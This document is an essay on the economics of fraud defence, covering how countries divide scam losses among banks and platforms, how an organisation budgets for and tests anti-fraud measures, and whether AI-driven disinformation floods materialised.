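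Speed matters because the money is hard to recover once it is sent. In the British data, sending banks got back 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and recovered nothing in 72% of cases. Victims may also be slow to notice the fraud. Frontier Economics cites evidence that investment scams take up to 18 months on average to be reported. That figure comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims, so it may not be typical of investment scams. But if victims commonly take even a few months to notice, a four-day hold can help them only if someone else spots the fraud first.

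How quickly victims pay depends on the scammer's story. Someone can pay a fake delivery fee within minutes of reading a text, whereas a romance scammer may spend weeks building trust. A short hold is more likely to help the delivery-fee victim, who may only need to look at the message again. The romance victim has had plenty of time to think and still wants to pay. If the bank refuses, this customer may use another bank, a risk that firms raised with the FCA. The bank therefore has reason to use the delay to try to change the customer's mind.

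### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Some frauds succeed no matter what the bank does, and somebody has to bear the loss. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for considering who could avoid a loss at the lowest cost. Making that party, the "least-cost avoider", pay for the loss gives it a reason to prevent such losses.

Suppose a fraudulent advert costs a bank's 1,000 customers £20,000 a year. The customers could halve the loss if each spent an hour a year investigating adverts, but at £20 an hour their time would be worth £20,000, twice what they would save. The bank could halve the loss with £3,000 of software, and the website could halve it by spending £500 on vetting the advertiser. If customers bear the loss, investigating adverts isn't worth their time. If the bank bears it, the bank buys the software, and everyone together is £7,000 better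 off. If the website bears it, the website vets the advertiser, and the combined gain is £9,500.

Usually several parties can each prevent part of the loss. Dividing the loss among them gives each a reason to act, but a weaker one than if it bore the whole loss. A measure that costs a bank £60 and prevents £100 of fraud is worthwhile overall, but a bank that bears half the loss would save only £50 and might not adopt it.

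British banks have a good case that others should pay too. According to PSR figures from 2024 cited by Frontier Economics, 69% of scams and 30% of the money lost can be traced to online platforms, including marketplaces and messaging services. Phone calls and texts account for 12% of scams but 31% of the money. A platform can remove one advert before thousands of people see it, while banks have to spot each fraudulent payment that results. In early December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

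### Four sets of rules

Governments have divided these losses in very different ways.

| Rules | Start | Who pays the victim | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement requirement | 7 October 2024 | Sending and receiving banks, half each | £85,000 per claim; banks may deduct up to £100 |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | 16 December 2024 | The bank if it failed in its duties; otherwise the phone company if it failed in its own; otherwise nobody | Covers phishing that leads to payments the victim did not authorize |
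| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Law passed in February 2025; duties begin once the government designates a sector | Firms that failed in their duties | No automatic refund |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Final vote due on 14 December 2026 | The customer's bank | Refunds for scams in which the fraudster poses as the bank, with conditions |

Under the British rules, the sending bank normally refunds the customer within five business days and recovers half from the bank that received the money. The scheme covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, so the building firm with the accounts clerk might be too big to qualify. It excludes payments abroad, to cryptocurrency exchanges and between a customer's own accounts. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was not careful enough, unless a vulnerability made the scam harder for that customer to resist.

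Singapore's framework doesn't cover most of the frauds that the British scheme is for. It applies when a fraudster uses a fake website or message to steal someone's login details and then empties the account. A victim of a romance scam who sends the money personally gets nothing. A bank's duties under the framework include blocking high-risk transactions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token.

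Australia's law requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Firms that don't can be fined more than A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from any of these firms, including platforms, but only if the firm broke the rules.

The British design gives banks more reason to invent new safeguards. A British bank owes its half even if it did everything right, so any new measure that stops fraud saves it money, whereas a Singaporean bank that has done everything on the list owes nothing and gains little by going further. The British design also gets money to victims faster, because nobody has to decide first which firm was at fault.

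But a British bank still bears only part of the cost of a hold and receives only part of the benefit. Holding the £5,000 payment with a 2% risk saves £50 on average, of which the sending bank gets £25. If the hold costs the bank £30 and the customer nothing, the bank will send the payment, even though holding it would save more than it costs overall. If the hold costs the bank £5 and the customer £60, the bank will hold the payment, even though the combined cost of £65 is more than the £50 saved.

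The EU's proposed rules are narrower than Britain's. A parliamentary committee approved them on 1 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Banks would have 15 business days to refund someone tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank, and would have to check the payee's name on every transfer. Pressure for change is growing in some member countries. In Ireland, more than 10% of people reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). Scams in which victims send the money themselves now make up over 45% of Irish payment fraud by value, or €74.8 million, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*.

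### What happened in Britain

Frontier Economics compared the first year of mandatory refunds with 2023, before banks began preparing for them. The value of scams over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, although it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of smaller scams.

In its announcement, the PSR attributes the whole £73 million fall to the policy. Frontier Economics concludes only that the policy caused at least part of it. Every bank came under the rules at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence is that fraud fell most where the incentives changed most. Before the scheme, the banks with the worst records received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the best. The five worst then cut their rates by 52% to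 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since unusually bad figures tend to improve. But banks also said in interviews that having to pay had prompted them to invest, and one called it "the main driver".

The fairest measure of what changed is the share of all money lost to these scams that banks refunded, which rose from 54% before the scheme to 65%. The PSR (2026) gives a refund rate of 88% for the 18 months to March 2026 and compares it with UK Finance's 61% for 2024. Frontier Economics explains that the PSR's rate leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The PSR's announcement also gives a rate of 97% for claims within the scheme's scope.

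Preventing fraud and handling claims cost banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This calculation leaves out refunds because they move a loss from the victim to the banks without reducing it.

The result is sensitive to what else one counts.

| Added to the calculation | Change per year | Running net benefit per year |
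|---|---|---|
| Observed fall in fraud, less banks' costs | | £17m to £29m |
| Likely fall in scams not yet reported | +£18m | £35m to £47m |
| Rise in scams involving payments abroad, if the policy caused all of it | −£39m | −£4m to £8m |
| PSR's earlier estimate of the cost of delays and friction | −£6m to −£25m | −£29m to £2m |

Frontier Economics leaves out the last row because it didn't measure friction itself. It also says fraud would probably have grown without the policy, partly because of AI. If losses would otherwise have risen by 10%, the policy prevented about another £35 million, enough to make even the lowest figure positive. The calculation also leaves out victims' distress. On money alone, the policy probably did slightly better than break even, but it may have made a small loss.

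The fall is also weak evidence about the slowest scams, because Frontier Economics could include only those that victims reported within six months. That limit excludes many investment frauds, where software that holds long, friendly conversations might help fraudsters most.

### Four objections to making banks pay

Customers who expect a refund might take less care. There is little sign of this so far, but the idea has hardly been tested. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, and it can't have made the others less careful. Banks rejected just 3% of claims by value for lack of care, although several told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. One bank rejected more than a quarter of claims on this ground and others rejected none, so the rate partly reflects how strict banks are. The £100 deduction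 gives customers some reason to be careful, as an insurance deductible does.

Surveys of victims are weaker evidence than surveys of the public. PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* surveyed a representative group of 1,012 adults and an additional 436 recent victims. The representative group is a good guide to what the public knows, but the additional victims may not resemble victims in general, particularly those too ashamed to tell anyone.

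People might also invent scams to claim refunds. Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. The true share of false claims must be higher, since successful ones look like honest claims, and a few banks suspect that false claims are increasing. Even if the true share were ten times the rejected share, 95% of the money would still be going to real victims.

Refused service is harder to measure. A bank that has to refund victims may avoid customers who seem likely to become one. Vulnerable people are most at risk, because when their vulnerability contributed to the scam, the bank can't deduct £100 from the refund or refuse it for carelessness. Frontier Economics found more friction for some vulnerable people, and for people paying cryptocurrency exchanges or sending money abroad, but no clear evidence of widespread harm. Use of Faster Payments kept growing, but that total would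 hardly change if banks closed the accounts of a few thousand people.

The objection best supported by the data is that fraud moves elsewhere. After several stable years, losses on payments abroad, which the scheme doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That increase equals more than half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been climbing since early 2023, so the policy can't explain all of the rise. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed believed fraudsters were changing their methods to get around the rules. A regulator that covers one kind of payment should therefore monitor the others from the first day.

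Britain may soon adjust its scheme. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and decisions for May 2027. It covers clearer guidance on how careful customers must be, and annual data on which platforms fraudsters use most. Publishing that data would show where making platforms share the liability might do the most good, though it would not itself make them pay.

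### When there is no payment

Holding or refunding payments doesn't protect voters who are persuaded of something false, because they haven't paid anything. When a campaign buys adverts, the platform could check who is behind them before taking the money. But the buyer may be open about its identity and still mislead people, and messages spread without paid adverts would avoid the check.

Institutions are better placed than voters because they can often delay the step that would cause harm. A journal can wait for a second reviewer before it publishes a paper, and a regulator can allow time for replies before it acts on a complaint.

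## Setting a budget and testing whether a defence works

Every second review takes staff time and every waiting period delays a decision, whether or not anyone is cheating. An organization with several possible defences therefore has to work out which ones are worth the time and money they take, and later check whether they worked.

### One organization's budget

Suppose an organization with 5,000 staff, who are paid $35 an hour and work 250 days a year, is considering four defences. Every figure below is an assumption to replace with a local one.

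- All staff spend an extra minute a day looking for suspicious messages. This takes 20,833 hours a year, worth $729,000.
- Clerks make a 15-minute call to confirm each of 2,000 changes to payment details. This takes 500 hours, worth $17,500.
- An extra email filter looks for tailored fraud and costs $20 per person, or $100,000. Staff receive 25 million honest emails a year from outside, and the filter wrongly quarantines one in 10,000. If each of those 2,500 false positives costs $20 in delay and searching, the total rises to $150,000.
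- The finance department holds the first payment to each of 3,000 new or changed accounts for two days. If each delay costs $10, the holds cost $30,000.

A defence pays for itself if it prevents losses at least equal to its cost. If a typical fraud costs $123,000, the FBI's average for business email compromise, the call-backs must stop one fraud every seven years to break even, and the minute of vigilance must stop six a year.

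How much loss each defence would prevent depends on what the organization stands to lose. Suppose with no defences it would lose an average of $300,000 a year: $200,000 through changed payment details, $60,000 to sham new suppliers and $40,000 in other ways. Call-backs prevent 80% of the losses from changed details, and holds prevent 25% of the losses from changed details and sham suppliers. The filter prevents 60% of all losses, and the extra vigilance prevents 20%.

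| Defence | Yearly cost | Loss prevented if used alone | Net gain if used alone | Net gain if call-backs are already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute of vigilance | $729,000 | $60,000 | −$669,000 | −$701,000 |
| Call-backs | $17,500 | $160,000 | $142,500 | |
| Filter | $150,000 | $180,000 | $30,000 | −$66,000 |
| Payment hold | $30,000 | $65,000 | $35,000 | −$5,000 |

The organization shouldn't buy the filter, even though it prevents the most loss on its own. Once clerks are making the calls, only $140,000 of losses remain, and the filter would prevent 60% of that, or $84,000. A filter supplier will quote $180,000, which is what the filter would prevent without the calls.

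The hold costs slightly more than it saves, but holding only the larger payments would do better. If a third of the payments are above $5,000 and account for 90% of the money at risk, holding only those would cost $10,000 and prevent $22,500 in losses.

The ranking is quite sensitive to some of the inputs:

- **Expected losses.** The filter is worth adding to call-backs once the organization expects to lose more than about $536,000 a year without defences. Above about $2 million, it is the best single defence.
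- **False positives.** If the filter wrongly quarantines one honest email in 1,000, it costs $600,000 a year and loses $420,000 even when used alone.
- **The number of requests.** An online marketplace that handles 100,000 changes of bank details a year would spend $875,000 on call-backs. It would need a cheaper check, such as comparing names automatically, and could save the calls for large accounts.
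- **Who does the checking.** If only the 100 people who can make payments spend the extra minute, it costs about $14,600 and pays for itself by preventing 5% of losses.

The budget leaves out costs to other people. If each supplier spends five minutes on the phone at the same wage, the calls cost suppliers about $5,800 a year. That doesn't change the decision here, but it would if each call kept a supplier waiting for half a day.

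### What to measure

The organization needs five figures to see whether the budget was right: hours of scrutiny, losses, honest messages rejected, time taken to decide, and the sender's break-even point.

Hours are the easiest to measure. Staff can log the time they spend on checks for one week each quarter, which is more reliable than asking them to estimate it at the end of the year.

Losses should be counted net of any money recovered, and they are hard to interpret because a few large frauds make up most of the total. At $123,000 per fraud, losses of $300,000 a year amount to about 2.4 frauds a year. If frauds occur independently, an organization with no defences at all would still have one fraud or none in about 30% of years. A year with few frauds after buying a filter is therefore weak evidence that the filter works.

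Surveys of losses have a similar problem, which Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley describe in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys*, a chapter of *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013). If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $50 to the average, which becomes $10 billion across 200 million adults. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the FTC discarded two answers out of about 5,000 that would have tripled its estimate. Errors don't cancel out, because people can greatly overstate a loss but can't report one below zero. An organization should be wary of taking its expected loss from a survey like this, particularly one published by a company that sells filters.

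People whose honest messages disappear often don't complain, since they may not know what happened. The organization can estimate how many honest messages its filter stops by opening a random sample of quarantined messages. If 60 out of 300 are honest and the filter quarantined 12,500 in the year, it stopped about 2,500 honest messages.

Defenders should measure the time to a decision for honest requests only, from arrival to action. The slowest tenth of these requests matter more than the average, because a supplier whose new bank details take six weeks to confirm may stop supplying.

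The sender's break-even point is the success rate below which a fraud stops paying. A bank-details request that costs $2 to send and would bring in $20,000 breaks even if one in 10,000 succeeds. Suppose an organization sends its own clerks 1,000 fake requests and they catch every one. The true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would earn a fraudster an average of $60 per message. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that fraudsters would lose money by trying.

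### Why counts of blocked messages mislead

Filters count blocked messages automatically, so annual reports often include the figure. Suppose a filter blocks 9,900 of 10,000 fraudulent messages in one month and 49,000 of 50,000 in the next. The number blocked has risen almost fivefold, but the number that got through has risen tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. The count of blocked messages also rises if the filter starts blocking more honest mail, and it falls if the defence works so well that fraudsters give up.

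A blocked $50 renewal notice also counts as much as a blocked request for $20,000. And many blocked messages may come from the same people. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) links over 30% of the scam incidents it examines to campaigns that reuse the same resources. The largest campaign accounted for 3,809 incidents and used all 18 of the study's story types. Blocking all of those incidents would count as thousands of successes, although one gang might be behind them all.

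### Random assignment

The most convincing way to test a defence is to give it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Any other differences between the two groups, such as how careful their members are, are then due to chance.

The trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health is the best field evaluation to copy. Its size and untrained control group made it possible to detect a difference of only 1.7 percentage points. If 10% of untrained staff click on a test email, a trial with one email needs about 4,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, to 8.3%. The organization with 5,000 staff would have to send several emails or run the trial jointly with other employers.

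Measuring losses directly takes far more data than measuring behaviour. If one payment in 1,000 to a new payee is fraudulent, a bank testing whether a warning cuts that by a fifth needs about 350,000 payments in each group. A large bank could collect that many in a few weeks. A company that suffers two or three frauds a year could never collect enough data, so it has to measure behaviour instead, such as whether clerks make the verification call.

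*ShieldUp!* (2025) describes a trial that measures behaviour well in some respects. It randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play a game about scams for about 15 minutes, watch scam-awareness videos and read safety tips for about 10, or play an unrelated game for about 8. The researchers tested how well participants could identify scams before, after and 21 days later. Three features are worth copying. The comparison with videos shows whether the game is better than what people would otherwise get, and the follow-up shows whether any benefit lasts. The test includes honest messages, so people who have only learned to distrust everything don't score well.

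For the 5,000 staff, the game would take $43,750 of time and the videos about $29,200, so the game would have to be worth about $14,600 more than the videos. The trial can't show whether it is, because it tests whether people recognize scams and doesn't measure whether they lose less money.

Randomly assigning employees within one company can also make a trial underestimate the benefit of training. If a trained employee reports a phishing email and the IT department deletes it from everyone's inbox, the untrained staff benefit too. Assigning whole offices instead of individuals reduces this problem only if the offices don't share an IT department.

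### Staggered introduction and simulated attacks

If managers refuse to leave half the staff unprotected, they can introduce the defence one department at a time, in random order, until everybody has it. Each month, they can compare the departments that have the defence with those still waiting. This removes the effect of anything that hits the whole company at once, such as a surge of fake invoices before Christmas. Britain's refund rules allowed no such comparison because they reached every bank at once. A company with ten departments still has a small sample, though, and one unlucky department can distort the result.

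Simulated attacks provide plenty of data quickly because the tester decides how many to send, but the tester also decides how hard they are to spot. Click rates at UC San Diego Health depended far more on the email than on the training, so a security manager could produce almost any trend by changing the subject line. Each round of tests should therefore include some of the same emails as the last. Staff also learn what the tests look like, and simulations rarely reproduce frauds in which the attacker spends two months befriending the target.

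Laboratory simulations give more control but are less realistic. In the test of *SCRIPTMIND*, the system that predicts a scammer's next move, participants sat in a conference room and followed a recorded phone scam. One group got no warning, another got a single alert when the caller asked for financial information, and the third saw continuous predictions. Everyone heard the same recording, so differences between the groups could come only from the warnings or chance. But the participants were judging somebody else's call and had no money at stake.

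Tests should also include time pressure. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that urgency was the cue most clearly associated with paying, especially among people in financial difficulty. This is only an association, and people who paid may remember more pressure than there was. The paper recommends randomized trials of cooling-off periods and warnings, which would show whether removing the urgency stops people paying. An organization could run a small trial of its own by adding a noon deadline to a random half of its test requests and comparing how many clerks skip the call in each half.

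### When fraud moves next door

A defence can pass all of these tests and still do little for society, because fraudsters may turn to other targets. Suppose call-backs cost the organization $17,500 a year and save it $160,000, but other firms then lose $120,000 more. The overall saving is $40,000, or $22,500 after paying for the calls. If other firms lost the full $160,000, society would be $17,500 worse off. The organization would be right to make the calls in either case, but a regulator deciding whether to require or subsidize them needs to know how much of the loss shifts to others.

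*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* includes a model of this problem, the weakest-target game. The attacker hits only the least protected defender, so each defender needs just slightly more protection than someone else. Everyone can end up spending more while the attacker still finds a victim.

Defences divert less fraud to other firms when fraudsters can't tell which firms have them. But a firm keeps more of the benefit for itself if it announces its call-backs on its website, so we might expect firms to post more of these notices than is best for society.

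Data from protected organizations alone can't show whether a defence has diverted attacks to others. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied attacks on 960 clients of an American security company and found slightly fewer attacks when somebody published a software flaw immediately instead of telling the maker first. They warned that the effect could well be the opposite for organizations without such protection, since attackers may have turned to them.

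A bank could measure displacement by varying the share of customers who get a defence from region to region. It might protect 80% in some regions and 20% in others, choosing both the regions and the customers at random. If unprotected customers lose more in the regions where most people are protected, fraud is probably moving from protected customers to unprotected ones. Where this test is impractical, it helps to track fraud in the nearest unprotected channel, such as payments abroad in the British case.

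### Why most possible attacks never happen

A defence doesn't always push fraud onto other targets, because some fraud stops being worthwhile anywhere. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though they reuse passwords and ignore security warnings. They argue that security depends on the weakest link only when one attacker studies one victim. An attacker who targets a million people gets the average result, so careful people protect careless ones by making the whole attack unprofitable. Even the least protected can escape, unlike in the weakest-target game.

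An attack may not pay for any of five reasons: it succeeds too rarely, it yields too little, too many attackers share the proceeds, an easier attack exists, or a bank stops the transfer.

Low success rates and small yields protect people less when automation makes each attempt cheap. Florêncio and Herley imagine that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and that software can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If each attempt costs 10 cents, breaking into one account costs $100,000. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, it costs $1,000, so an account holding $5,000 is worth attacking. Better software might also find the dog's name for far more than 1% of people.

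Attackers who use the same method have to split the gain. If 100 of them use it, they all find the same account, and each gets an average of $50 of the $5,000. *Small World*, a study of such collisions, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone, and that the problem gets worse as victims become rarer. Cheap automation doesn't remove this limit on attackers and may strengthen it, since everyone can use the same tools. Collisions limit how many fraudsters can make a living, but they don't reduce the account owner's loss, which is $5,000 whether one attacker takes it or 100 share it.

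Defenders can rely less than before on attackers choosing easier attacks. Researchers found an elegant way to make European card terminals accept a stolen card without its PIN, but Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals didn't need it while the same shops accepted American cards that had no PIN. Labour-intensive attacks have been unattractive for the same reason, and these are the attacks that automation makes cheaper. Unlike the attackers in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who spends only a few cents on each person doesn't have to look for visible wealth.

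Personalized persuasion weakens the bank's ability to stop the money least, because that defence doesn't depend on how the fraudster persuaded the customer. It also protects both careful and careless customers. Florêncio and Herley thought it might give a bank a better return than technology that helps customers avoid being deceived, and their case is stronger when fraudsters can tailor messages cheaply.

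### Did the predicted floods arrive?

Experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes in the 2024 American presidential election, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Campaigns hardly used AI in their adverts that year. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). That implies they spent less than about $62,000 in 2024.

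This money went into promoting a small number of adverts rather than many tailored messages. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 AI adverts by early September, an average of nearly half a million dollars of promotion each. Campaigns were using AI to make ordinary adverts and show them to large audiences, as one would expect if reaching people costs much more than writing the messages. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

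Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that AI-generated political adverts didn't sway voters. Groups affiliated with the Republicans ran 90% of them, and the party lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. But an election has no control group, so the Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. A campaign could have tested their effect by showing them only in randomly chosen districts.

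Covert campaigns are harder to count. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). That is a small number, but some outlets published the stories, and readers trust a local newspaper more than a stranger's post. The figure covers only one operation, which OpenAI detected on its own service. An operation using a freely available model could have gone unnoticed.

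Tailoring isn't common in reported phishing emails either. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues rated 8.6% of real targeted emails as personalized, compared with 75% to 92% of the emails AI models wrote for their study. Fraudsters could evidently have tailored much more than they did. Part of the difference may be due to the sample, since it contains only emails that somebody recognized and reported, and a well-tailored email is less likely to be among them.

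The clearest cases of flooding are at institutions that have to read what people send them, such as the STOC conference and the curl software project, though many of the senders were honest. Easier writing removed most of the effort of approaching these institutions, whereas a political campaign still has to pay to reach each viewer.
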